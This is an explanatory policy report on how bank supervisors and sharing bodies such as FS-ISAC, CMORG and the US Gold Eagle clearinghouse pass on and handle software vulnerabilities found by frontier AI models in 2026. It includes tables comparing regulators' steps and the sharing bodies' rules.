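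Equifax, the US credit bureau, had a public warning as well as a private one. On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building websites, for which a patch already existed. The next day Equifax's security staff told colleagues to install the patch within 48 hours, but they missed one system. Attackers entered through it in May, and Equifax did not notice them until 29 July, after they had taken personal data on about 147 million Americans.

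In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with two federal agencies, 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The FCA fined its British arm £11.2 million in October 2023 for failing to oversee data it had sent to its American parent. Equifax's settlement was several hundred times what First American paid, mainly because criminals took the data from Equifax. The penalties in these cases reflected the damage far more than the length of the delay.

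In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined Capital One $80 million after an intruder copied data on about 106 million people. The OCC said the bank had assessed risks poorly before moving its systems to the cloud and had not corrected the deficiencies in time.

In all three cases the penalty came after the weakness had become public. Supervisors may also act on negligence that stays private, but when their private findings get a weakness fixed, the public record doesn't show it. A bank's directors reading that record would conclude that the danger lies in a weakness becoming public.

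### Swift's controls after the Bangladesh Bank theft

Bodies other than supervisors can also make a bank fix its defences. In February 2016 thieves broke into the network of Bangladesh's central bank and used its Swift connection to order transfers of almost $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed stopped most of the transfers, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The thieves had exploited one customer's poor security without breaking into Swift's own network. Every bank that accepts Swift messages depends on the security of the others.

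Swift, a cooperative owned by its member institutions, responded with a Customer Security Programme. Its first set of controls, published in 2017, had 16 mandatory items and 11 advisory ones, covering areas such as access to the machines that send payment messages. Every year, each customer must state whether it complies, and since 2021 it has needed an independent assessment to support its answer. Other banks can ask to see the result before they do business with the customer. Swift can also report non-compliance to the customer's supervisor.

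This arrangement reaches thousands of institutions in countries whose supervisors have few cyber specialists. It shows which banks have weak general defences, but not which have a particular flaw. The mandatory controls include timely security updates, and Swift's guidance has suggested installing critical patches within a month and those one grade less severe within two months. A model can now turn a patch into an exploit in less than a day, so a fully compliant bank may be exposed for nearly all of that month.

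### What authorities asked for in 2026

Supervisors reacted quickly to Mythos Preview. The table lists the main steps, mostly as Crisanto and colleagues describe them.

| Authority | Main step | What it asked of firms | New legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, FCA and Treasury (UK) | Joint statement, 15 May | Board oversight, faster handling of flaws, control of supplier risk, recovery plans | No |
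| ECB (euro area) | Letter to chief executives, 7 July | Proactive measures to keep systems secure, with management and resources to match | No |
| BaFin (Germany) | President's remarks, 12 May | Faster patching | No, but a new type of short inspection |
| OSFI (Canada) | Two risk bulletins | Timely, usable information for boards | No |
| APRA and ASIC (Australia) | Letters, 30 April and 8 May | Faster patching, fewer exposed systems, tests of key controls | No |
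| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular, June | A review of defences that assumes attacks at machine speed | Not yet: a testing framework is in development |
| Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan | Formal request, 22 May | Short-term measures against frontier AI threats | No |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Task force with banks, 28 July | Joint work on guidance and defences | No |
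| New York Department of Financial Services | Guidance, 21 May | Fewer points of attack, better detection and recovery | No |
| Federal Reserve (US) | Speech, 1 May; testimony, 4 June | Nothing specific | No |

The British statement is typical in tone. The FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury warned that current AI models already outperform skilled practitioners, and do so faster and at lower cost. They called it essential that firms can protect themselves and detect, contain and respond to attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In September, a follow-up FCA review of several firms found that vulnerability discovery was speeding up faster than firms' ability to respond.

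Australia went further than most in planning for failure. Its Council of Financial Regulators got a briefing from the Australian Signals Directorate, a spy agency, then told institutions to keep building contingency plans, including back-up payment arrangements, according to Capital Brief's *Regulators and security agencies sound alarm on frontier AI threat*. In his August letter to the G20, Bailey likewise asked firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*.

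US federal authorities asked for the least. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of flaws, including in banking. Her proposals were mainly for supervisors, who should keep up with developments, talk regularly to banks of all sizes and review their own approach in light of industry feedback. President Trump's executive order that week, which set up Gold Eagle, did not require AI companies to get a licence. By October, US and European regulators were looking closely at banks' AI agents, their safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruption, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

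### Old rules, applied faster

Crisanto and colleagues work for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors. They conclude that authorities are reusing existing rules on cyber risk and resilience and asking firms to carry them out faster. The table supports this conclusion, since none of the steps it lists created a new legal duty when the authority took it, and most were letters, speeches or guidance.

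The authorities covered by the paper commented on it before publication, and a supervisor has reason to prefer the conclusion that its rules were already sound. Testing the finding therefore requires more than counting new rules.

Existing rules can become stricter in practice without any change to their text. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) advises that the British statement adds no requirements but signals how the FCA expects firms to interpret the ones they have. If a rule demands "timely" repair and the regulator has announced that attackers now move in hours, a bank that takes six weeks will find its delay harder to defend.

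The ECB has changed its position the most in substance. In May it asked banks to use the AI tools they already have to look harder for vulnerabilities, "even minor ones". That reverses the usual practice of leaving lesser flaws for later and creates much more work.

BaFin and the Hong Kong authority are the best candidates for real exceptions. BaFin has a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which check one thing and take far less time than a full review. They are much better suited to a severe new flaw than a test that lasts a year. The Hong Kong authority could make its framework compulsory, which would create a new obligation. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has also added to the usual list of risks the possibility that a foreign government's decision could cut a bank off from an AI provider. The United States showed in June how that could happen.

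None of the official steps that Crisanto and colleagues describe says how many days a bank has to fix a weakness. The closest is the voluntary guidance that Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group issued in June, in which it expected repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. Supervisors have a good reason to avoid a fixed deadline, because a rushed patch can take a bank offline. But a bank would like to know whether its supervisor is more concerned about that risk or about the risk of leaving the weakness unfixed for longer.

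Banks have reason to fear being penalised for outages caused by rushed patches. In December 2022 British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million over a move to a new computer system that had locked many customers out of their accounts. That was a huge planned migration, not an emergency patch, but any chief information officer will remember it when asked to skip a week of testing. The Institute of International Finance, a trade association for large financial firms, wants supervisors to accept more planned downtime and treat it as a sign of responsible security. Banks would benefit from this, but the request is fair. If supervisors demand faster patching and punish every resulting outage, banks will keep patching slowly and only improve their paperwork.

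### May a supervisor warn the other banks?

Suppose a test at one British bank reveals a severe flaw in the invented payments package that 40 banks run, and no patch exists. The supervisor has now learned in confidence something that the other 39 banks need to know.

British law makes it a crime for the regulators' staff to disclose confidential information about a firm without consent, with exceptions. They may publish a summary that does not let readers identify anyone, which is how the Bank of England can share lessons from CBEST. They may also disclose information where that helps the regulator do its own job, and protecting the other British banks that run the package would seem to qualify. EU law is tighter. Supervisors may exchange confidential information with other authorities, but they may generally give it to anyone else only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify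 the bank. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, however, lets an authority pass on anonymised information about similar threats when a firm reports an incident.

In the United States, information about a weakness belongs to the agency, which has wide discretion to release it. Federal supervisors have warned the whole sector about a shared flaw before. In April 2014 their joint council told banks to patch Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, as soon as possible. Heartbleed was already public and had a patch, so the warning revealed no secret. A warning about a flaw still under embargo would be confidential, so the public record can't show how often supervisors send one.

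The law therefore seems to allow some kind of warning in all three places. The harder problem is that a warning must be specific to be useful, since "payment software may contain flaws" gives security teams nothing to act on. If the supervisor names the package, 39 security teams know where to look, but this also exposes the supplier, whose business the secrecy rules may protect as well. If only a few banks use the package, their competitors may work out which one had the test. Every additional recipient could also leak the name, and an attacker with a good model would then know which program to examine.

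A supervisor can work around this in a few ways. It can press the tested bank to tell the maker immediately and to consent to a wider warning. It can instruct the other British banks to take a protective step, such as restricting which machines can reach the payments server, without explaining why. A bank would probably obey, though it might guess the reason. To reach the banks abroad, it can tell their supervisors, who then face the same choice under their own laws.

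The quickest way to warn other banks is often through the bank that found the flaw, because it can describe the problem in its own words without revealing anything its supervisor wrote. APRA has urged organisations with early access to frontier models to share vulnerability information with their peers. Banks are reluctant to do this because they would be admitting a weakness to their rivals. A supervisor is well placed to reduce that reluctance by asking for the bank's consent to share the information and promising it anonymity.

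## Which bodies pass warnings between banks, and how do they differ?

Banks that warn others about a flaw usually do so through a sharing body, an organisation in which financial firms, and sometimes authorities, share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Most of these bodies developed to share details of attacks, such as the web address behind a fraudulent email. Banks lose little by passing on these details, because the attackers already know what they did. A warning about an unpatched flaw is riskier, since it would help any attacker who saw it. Only some of the bodies accept such warnings, and they differ on whether supervisors should see them.

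### FS-ISAC keeps supervisors out

The best-known sharing body is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit founded in the United States in 1999. It now works worldwide, and its member firms hold $100 trillion in assets, according to FS-ISAC (2025).

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* restrict membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Regulators and supervisors may not use FS-ISAC's channels, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information, for instance to protect their own systems. A central bank's security team might therefore qualify, but its bank examiners would not.

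Members may submit news of attacks, lessons from past incidents and "non-public vulnerabilities discovered or suspected", so FS-ISAC does accept unpatched flaws. A submission goes through three steps:

1. A member sends the information through FS-ISAC's alert platform, its secure chat or email, or directly to its analysts.
2. Software or an analyst confirms that the sender is a real member, picks out the technical details and compares them with other reports.
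3. FS-ISAC sends an alert to groups of members, which it defines by region, membership level or shared interest. It leaves out the sender's name unless the sender agrees to include it.

The staff can usually see who sent a report, so they can go back with questions, while competitors see only the alert.

Each alert carries a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling system that security teams use around the world to control who may see a message. FS-ISAC defines the colours as follows:

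- **Red:** only the recipients whom the sender chose.
- **Amber:** staff who need to know, and service providers whose contracts oblige them to keep the information confidential.
- **Green:** also peers, trusted government bodies and other critical industries, but not through public channels.
- **White:** anyone.

A message without a label counts as Amber, which can hinder a repair. A bank that receives an Amber alert about a commercial payments package can raise it with the maker if their contract covers confidentiality. If the flaw is in an open source library, the bank has no contract with the volunteers who maintain it, so it isn't allowed to tell them. The bank that sent the alert would have to contact the volunteers itself or choose a less restrictive label.

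Sharing bodies can also define the colours differently. In 2022 the international association that maintains the protocol renamed White as Clear and created a stricter version of Amber. Its ordinary Amber lets recipients warn their own clients, but FS-ISAC's Amber does not. A bank that belongs to two sharing bodies has to check which body's definition applies to each warning.

Competition law also limits the alerts. FS-ISAC can describe a flaw in a supplier's product, but neither its staff nor its members may use its forums to recommend a joint boycott. Each firm must decide for itself whether to keep buying from the supplier.

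FS-ISAC also has formal agreements with the US and British cyber agencies and with Europol, the EU's police agency, and informal ties with agencies in the Netherlands, Singapore and Australia. These arrangements mainly bring government warnings to banks. FS-ISAC shares a member's information with these agencies only with the member's explicit permission, and does not name the member.

### A separate room for supervisors

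FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and financial regulators. Subscribers can exchange information about incidents, threats and vulnerabilities, including weaknesses at suppliers that could affect the whole sector. Subscribing does not make an authority a member of FS-ISAC, and the forum's rules do not give subscribers automatic access to what banks submit to FS-ISAC.

Supervisors evidently also want protection from exposure. CERES lets them submit information anonymously, and the rules describe private ownership as an advantage because journalists cannot use the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain the database. Nobody learns who sent an anonymous submission, which protects the sender better than the banks' side of FS-ISAC does but makes it harder to ask follow-up questions.

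### What FS-ISAC did about AI-found flaws

FS-ISAC responded to Mythos with its *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026) on 19 April, 12 days after Project Glasswing opened. It labelled the advisory White so that anyone could read it. The advisory warned that traditional assumptions about managing vulnerabilities no longer held.

FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* is more useful because it includes lessons from members that had access to frontier models. Firms without access could therefore learn from their methods, though not about particular flaws. Its main advice is to patch internet-facing systems first, assume that attackers are exploiting a flaw or soon will be, and cut repair times to hours or days. It also includes advice to stop assuming that other safeguards make up for a missing patch.

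Two of FS-ISAC's recommendations are hard to combine. It wants firms to patch faster, but also to wait before adopting new open source software, so that someone has time to find its flaws. Open source projects often include security fixes in new releases, so a bank needs a way to identify those releases to avoid delaying the fixes.

The advisory's most ambitious recommendation is that members work with peers and suppliers to find vulnerabilities, then develop and test fixes before anyone discloses the flaws. Banks would help with repairs during the embargo, when most of them now hear nothing. It doesn't set out a procedure for this, including who would choose the participating banks.

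### The Analysis and Resilience Center

The largest US firms have a second, more exclusive body, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk. Eight big banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, founded its forerunner under FS-ISAC in 2016. The forerunner became the center in 2020, which admits financial and energy companies whose failure could do damage on a national scale. The center studies how an attack on one firm or shared system could spread to others, and it works with the Treasury and US security agencies.

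A small group like this suits a flaw in a system that only a few firms operate but many others depend on, such as a clearing system. An alert to all of FS-ISAC would tell thousands of people about a weakness that only a handful could fix. But the center publishes little about its work, so outsiders can't tell whether its members share details of unpatched flaws or mostly study general risks.

### Britain puts supervisors inside

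Unlike FS-ISAC, Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) has about 25 members, with the authorities sitting alongside the firms, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. One of its two chairs is a senior executive of the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the other comes from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The Bank of England and UK Finance jointly staff its project office.

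CMORG is mainly a planning group. It identifies risks to the whole sector, produces guidance and oversees the plan for responding to a large incident. It does not send banks daily alerts.

The Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre (FSCCC) passes warnings between banks in the UK. FS-ISAC's British arm took over running it in November 2025, and any UK financial institution may apply to join. According to FS-ISAC's *Enabling the sector's defense against systemic threats*, members get sector-wide intelligence every day. During an incident, the centre also informs the relevant authorities and brings public and private bodies together to share information and advice.

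This arrangement has a gap for AI-found flaws. A serious vulnerability that nobody has exploited may not count as an incident, so the centre might not inform the authorities. The banks might still report it to the regulators under Britain's notification rules.

### CMORG's 2026 guidance

CMORG became the main channel between the British authorities and the industry on frontier AI. The April talks about Mythos took place there, and the joint statement published by the FCA in May said the authorities would continue to engage with firms through it. CMORG's AI Taskforce held a webinar on 14 May and published guidance in early June.

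The guidance covers management as well as technology, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). Under the guidance, firms should put a named executive in charge, set repair targets according to risk, and decide in advance on emergency procedures and how much loss of service they would accept for a faster repair. If a firm can't patch at once, it should limit the danger in other ways, such as by restricting access to the system.

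Deciding in advance how much disruption to accept is probably the most valuable item, because it addresses the reason banks patch slowly. A technology chief who must get an outage approved while attackers are already at work loses the time a faster patching team would have saved.

CMORG advises firms to work collectively by knowing their critical suppliers, contacting vendors and sector partners early, planning for large coordinated patching exercises and joining trusted sharing groups. This advice doesn't specify who should be told about an unpatched flaw, or when. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) notes that CMORG expects the guidance to evolve.

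The Bank of England says CMORG's guidance is optional and does not amount to a supervisory expectation. But the joint statement in May advised firms to keep up with CMORG's publications on frontier AI, and a supervisor co-chairs the group. A bank that had never read the guidance would look careless after a breach.

### Europe has several bodies with different jobs

The Euro Cyber Resilience Board, which the ECB chairs, brings together the operators of Europe's shared payment and settlement systems. In 2020 it started the Cyber Information and Intelligence Sharing Initiative (CIISI-EU). Central banks, important suppliers, Europol and the EU's cyber agency ENISA also take part. Central banks join as operators of systems such as T2, not as overseers of the others. A central bank can therefore share its own weaknesses with its peers while a separate department supervises those peers.

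The EU's systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF) is for authorities only. It connects them across countries and does not pass warnings between banks. The ESRB recommended it after concluding that financial authorities had no good way to coordinate during a major cyber incident, and the EU's three financial supervisory agencies began setting it up in 2024. In principle, authorities could use it to discuss a very dangerous flaw before an attack, but one of them would first have to know about the flaw, and EU banks have no duty to report it.

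Nordic Financial CERT (computer emergency response team) is an industry body, like FS-ISAC. Financial firms in the Nordic countries own it and use it to share intelligence and get help with attacks. Nordic banks often operate in several of these countries, so a regional body suits them better than five national ones would.

Some countries also have their own centres. The Dutch centre, FI-ISAC, works with the banking association and a team from the central bank on a twice-yearly report on threats to the sector, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025). The report draws partly on a private survey of the members' security experts. The banking association has also placed a liaison officer in the Dutch cyber agency.

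The Digital Operational Resilience Act allows EU financial firms to share intelligence in trusted groups. Firms must tell their supervisor that they have joined a group, but not what its members discuss.

### Asia's new task forces

In 2014, financial firms founded F-ISAC Japan, an industry body with a model similar to FS-ISAC's. In 2026, authorities in Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore set up their own groups to deal with frontier AI, as Crisanto and colleagues describe.

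The Hong Kong Monetary Authority led the creation of a Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks, in which public and private experts exchange threat intelligence. The Monetary Authority of Singapore formed a task force with the country's banking association to share ways of using AI for security and write guidance. Japan's Financial Services Agency set up a working group of financial firms, technology companies, government agencies and the central bank to develop a common understanding of the threat.

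A supervisor convened all three of the newest groups, so they resemble CMORG more than FS-ISAC. This may be because they started quickly. A supervisor can call banks to a meeting within days, while an industry body has to recruit members and agree on rules. None of the three lists exchanging unpatched flaws among its stated purposes.

### The bodies side by side

In the table, TLP stands for the Traffic Light Protocol, and a dash marks an uncertain point.

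| Body | Members and who runs it | Supervisors inside? | Unpatched flaws or threat news? | Anonymity and labels | Reach | Work on AI-found flaws in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Financial firms and trade associations; a non-profit organisation runs it | No, with a narrow exception | Both | Alerts omit the sender's name; TLP | Worldwide | Advisory on 19 April, later updated |
| CERES | Central banks and supervisors; FS-ISAC runs it | Yes, no banks | Both | Anonymous if the sender wishes; TLP | Worldwide | — |
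| Analysis and Resilience Center | Largest US financial and energy firms, which also run it | No, but it works with the Treasury | — | — | United States | — |
| CMORG | About 25 firms and authorities; Bank of England and UK Finance run it | Yes, as co-chair | Neither: planning and guidance | Members know one another; TLP on documents | UK | Webinar in May, guidance in June |
| FSCCC | Any UK financial institution may apply; FS-ISAC's UK arm runs it | During incidents | Threat news and notices of critical security issues | — | UK | — |
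| CIISI-EU | European market infrastructure, central banks, suppliers, Europol and ENISA; the ECB chairs its parent board | Central banks, as operators | Mainly threat news | TLP | EU | — |
| EU-SCICF | EU and national authorities; EU supervisory agencies run it | Yes, no banks | Neither: coordination in a crisis | — | EU | — |
| Nordic Financial CERT | Nordic financial firms, which also run it | No | Mainly threat news | — | Nordic countries | — |
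| F-ISAC Japan | Japanese financial firms, which also run it | No | Mainly threat news | — | Japan | — |
| Hong Kong task force | Public and private experts; the Monetary Authority leads it | Yes | Threat news | — | Hong Kong | Created for AI-driven threats |
| Singapore task force | Monetary Authority and banking association | Yes | Neither: guidance and ways to use AI | — | Singapore | Created for AI-driven threats |
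| Japanese working group | Financial and technology firms and authorities; the Financial Services Agency leads it | Yes | Neither: common understanding | — | Japan | Created for frontier AI |

FS-ISAC and CERES are the only bodies in the table whose rules clearly invite reports of vulnerabilities that are not yet public. FS-ISAC excludes supervisors, while CERES admits only them. The bodies that include both banks and supervisors mostly produce plans, guidance and general intelligence.

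### How far one warning would travel

The invented payments package from earlier sections, which 40 banks run, illustrates these rules. Suppose one of the 20 American banks learns of the flaw before a patch exists and decides to warn the others through FS-ISAC.

The bank first has to choose a label. Red would limit the warning to recipients the bank lists, but the bank doesn't know which other banks run the package; only the maker does. Amber would reach those banks but also many firms that have never used the package. FS-ISAC sorts its members by region, membership level and interest, and none of these is likely to match the customers of one software company.

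It is probably best to ask the maker for help first. If the maker agrees, it can warn its customers directly or tell FS-ISAC which members to include in a Red alert. The maker may refuse, because customers and competitors would learn from an alert that the product is unsafe before the maker has anything to offer customers.

Even a successful alert might miss some of the other 39 banks. The 15 EU banks and five British ones would get it only if they belonged to FS-ISAC. FS-ISAC's UK arm runs the FSCCC, but a British bank that belonged only to the FSCCC would not automatically receive the alert. Amber information may not leave FS-ISAC's membership without permission from the bank that sent it.

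No supervisor would learn of the flaw through FS-ISAC, and neither would the US cyber agency, unless the sender agreed.

### Should supervisors be in the room?

The argument for keeping supervisors out is that banks will be more candid without them. A bank that admits to a serious unpatched flaw in front of its supervisor gives the supervisor a reason to ask, at the next examination, why the flaw is still there. Even if the supervisor sincerely promises not to use what it hears, it will still know about the flaw. New York's case against First American, which relied partly on the company's own penetration test, shows why a bank's lawyers might advise it to stay quiet.

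The argument for including supervisors is that they can work out, for example, that 40 banks run the same software package, when each bank knows only what it runs itself. A supervisor can also warn firms that belong to no sharing body and contact colleagues abroad. Unlike an industry body, it can assure banks that it will tolerate an outage caused by an emergency repair.

Evidence on this question is limited. The most direct is the FSB's review of the Netherlands, published in November 2025, which found that Dutch authorities took part in many forums with large and sometimes overlapping memberships. Depending on who attended, participants might be reluctant to speak openly, especially if doing so would reveal a possible vulnerability. The FSB recommended that the authorities regularly check each group's purpose and membership and explain them to participants.

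This only partly supports the candour argument. The reviewers blamed the size and mixture of the groups and did not single out supervisors. They relied on a questionnaire that the Dutch authorities answered and on talks with those authorities, so the report does not record what banks said in private. The reviewers wrote only that firms "may be hesitant", and nobody counted the warnings that banks had held back.

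Banks are also reluctant to share information with competitors. When UK Finance announced plans for what became the FSCCC, its then chief executive, Stephen Jones, said the centre would need "circles of trust" because firms would be "sharing their dirty laundry", according to FStech's *UK banks to set up cyber security centre*. He was talking about trust between the participating institutions, and excluding the supervisor does not improve that.

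A forum run by a regulator can still attract banks. The FCA's Cyber Coordination Groups have met since 2017 and have 139 members, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA cyber coordination group good and poor practices* (2025). Security chiefs use them to compare experience, for example of reconnecting to a supplier after an incident. One insight from the 2025 discussions was that FS-ISAC and CMORG could be highly effective for communicating with suppliers collectively. Firms seem willing to discuss methods and past incidents with a regulator present, but that doesn't show they would tell it about an unfixed flaw.

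As a compromise, the Dutch central bank, which also supervises banks, separates the two jobs internally. Staff on the central banking side gather threat intelligence and run security tests, and an information barrier limits what passes between them and the supervisors. After an incident some years ago, the central bank and the Dutch markets regulator also created an internal forum called Cyborg, where specialists from testing, crisis management and supervision can exchange information about technology and cyber risks.

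The FSB found that during an incident the barrier restricts what the supervisor can pass on, and that the central banking team or the cyber agency must verify information and work out how far it can help. The reviewers urged the authorities to share more information sooner so that firms could defend themselves. Attackers can now work so quickly that even a few hours' delay for internal clearance matters.

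On this evidence, it seems excessive to exclude supervisors from every forum or to expect banks to disclose unpatched flaws in a large meeting that a supervisor chairs. General advice can safely go through a group like CMORG. Warnings about an unpatched flaw seem better shared in a small group of affected banks, through an intermediary that removes the sender's name. The supervisor should be told that the flaw exists and how many firms it affects, but not which firm reported it. In a small group, though, the supervisor may still guess which bank that was.

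Nobody has published figures that compare how many unpatched flaws banks share under each design, so the answer could change if somebody did.

### Where small banks fit

FS-ISAC lets US community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets sign up to receive only information that is critical to the whole sector. Those that choose this option don't use its member platforms, so they miss the discussion in which larger banks work out what a warning means. This suits a bank without its own analysts, which needs to know what to patch and would struggle to use a daily stream of technical reports.

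In Britain, a small bank can apply to join the FSCCC on the same basis as a large one. It has little chance of getting one of CMORG's 25 or so seats, which go mainly to big firms, though UK Finance represents the industry there.

The companies that supply small banks' main systems may not be members of FS-ISAC. FS-ISAC admits companies that sell cybersecurity products, but they cannot use its alert platform or chat. A company that makes banking software and is neither a regulated financial firm nor a security vendor doesn't clearly fit any membership category. An alert could therefore reach hundreds of small banks that can't fix the flaw but not the company that can. CMORG's advice to contact vendors early matters most for these banks, although they have the least influence over their vendors.

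FS-ISAC is also an obvious way for Glasswing partners to pass their findings to small banks, because a partner could reach many of them with one anonymous message.

### Where AI companies fit

None of these bodies appears to have a standing channel for AI companies to report flaws directly. An AI company is not a regulated financial firm, so it cannot become a full member of FS-ISAC. If it sells security tools to banks, it could join as a vendor, but it would not see the alerts. CMORG and the FSCCC have no membership category for AI companies. Japan's working group, which includes technology firms, comes closest to bringing the AI and financial industries together.

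FS-ISAC distributes reports from outside sources, such as cyber agencies and trade associations, and its rules allow other organisations to supply them too. An AI company could probably report a flaw under these rules today. FS-ISAC would still have to check technical claims from a company it doesn't oversee, and decide how widely to send them. Because models are finding thousands of flaws, it would need many more analysts to do this for every report.

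For now, the more practical route is through a partner bank. If a model finds a flaw while scanning the bank's software, the bank, as a member, can submit it to FS-ISAC. The rules cover weaknesses at a supplier to the bank or to the sector, so a flaw in a shared product qualifies. But the bank has to be willing to send the warning, and AI companies without bank customers can't use this route.

AI companies have their own sharing arrangement through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines vulnerabilities as weaknesses in the AI models themselves, such as ways to get round their safeguards, so a flaw that a model finds in a bank's payment software is outside the definition.

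The US government set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which covers all critical industries, partly to fill this gap. A financial sharing body would still be useful because it knows whom to call at each bank.

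## What happens to a flaw sent to Gold Eagle, and is the sender protected?

Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models find. It collects reports, removes duplicates and false alarms, and is supposed to pass the serious flaws to people who can fix them. Reporting is voluntary. A bank that reports a flaw has fairly strong legal protection on paper, but the law providing it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and lawyers aren't sure it covers the route a report takes.

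### Who runs it and who takes part

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA. The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July and said the agencies had used existing authorities and resources, which suggests that the task came with no new money.

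The clearinghouse sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The administration did not say at the launch which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

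Several security specialists think the Treasury is the wrong home for Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that researchers and software makers have decades of trust in other bodies and none in the Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships, which the administration had cut. The Treasury's ties to the large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, help when a warning has to reach banks quickly, but the people who write patches mostly work elsewhere.

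At the launch, the White House credited "open-source software partners" and American infrastructure companies but named none of them. A senior official told reporters that Anthropic's Mythos would be among the models used to look for flaws. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions still unanswered two weeks later, including which AI companies, software makers and infrastructure operators would take part, and which operators would see the findings.

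### One report, from intake to patch

Suppose an AI company's model finds a severe flaw in the invented payments package that 40 banks run, and the company reports it to Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle appears to collect AI-generated vulnerability reports and pass selected ones to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform run by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes this arrangement, which fits CISA's own description in August, though some published accounts describe Gold Eagle as part of VINCE. Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) says Gold Eagle does the initial screening, and reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE. CISA has also told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly,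 according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A researcher who finds one flaw by hand would therefore skip Gold Eagle, which is meant for senders with AI findings in bulk.

Gold Eagle next checks whether somebody has already reported the same flaw. This could save work, since maintainers had already patched some of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. But Gold Eagle can only compare a report with others it has received, and most finders go straight to the software's maker. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris expects a narrower gain, with participants spending less computing power scanning the same targets.

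The next step is to check whether the flaw is real. An official said at the launch that government and industry engineers would work on validated flaws together. Carnegie Mellon told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before CERT/CC's staff saw them. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks concern about false reports is a bit outdated, because users of bug-finding AI models have become better at weeding them out. Moussouris thinks validation is still largely human work. The experience of curl's maintainer with Anthropic's reports supports her view, at least for findings that nobody checked before sending.

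CERT/CC and CISA already share a method for ranking flaws, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. The analyst answers questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how much harm they could do, and the answers lead to a recommended action rather than a numerical score. The same flaw can matter a great deal to a bank that uses the faulty software for payments and very little to one that uses it for staff training. Moussouris therefore doubts that a central body can give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency one order of repairs that suits all three. A software maker can still use a central ranking to decide which patch to write first.

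If the payments flaw qualifies, CERT/CC, which has coordinated disclosure since 1988, opens a case in VINCE. The finder, the maker and the coordinators can discuss the flaw there, and account permissions control who can read the case. VINCE replaced CERT/CC's email-based process in 2020. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, the factors it considers before taking on a report include whether the flaw affects several makers, whether it could cause nationwide or worldwide damage, and whether the finder wants to stay anonymous. The payments package has only one maker, which an AI company could contact itself, so the case for CERT/CC's help would depend on how much damage the flaw could do. A flaw in a small open source library used in fifty products would be a much better fit, because no finder can easily contact fifty makers.

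The maker then decides whether to write a patch. Gold Eagle coordinates the work but cannot order anyone to fix a flaw or install an update. It also tells operators which patches matter most, the task critics consider most promising. Lorenc called explaining a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government."

It is less clear whether the 40 banks would hear anything before the patch. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to share details of flaws with the people concerned without leaks. Mayer Brown could not tell how long findings would stay confined to participants, or whether a participating software maker could warn customers outside the programme. These questions matter for the invented package because half of its users are European or British banks, and the launch announcement mentions only American companies.

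### No published results

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws. Nearly five months later, there appear to be no public figures for how many reports it has received, or how many were duplicates, reached VINCE or led to a patch. Anthropic's dashboard has many faults but does provide such counts.

Some secrecy is necessary because a list of open cases would help attackers, but publishing totals would not. At the start, Moussouris urged the government to record how long repairs took before Gold Eagle existed, since otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped.

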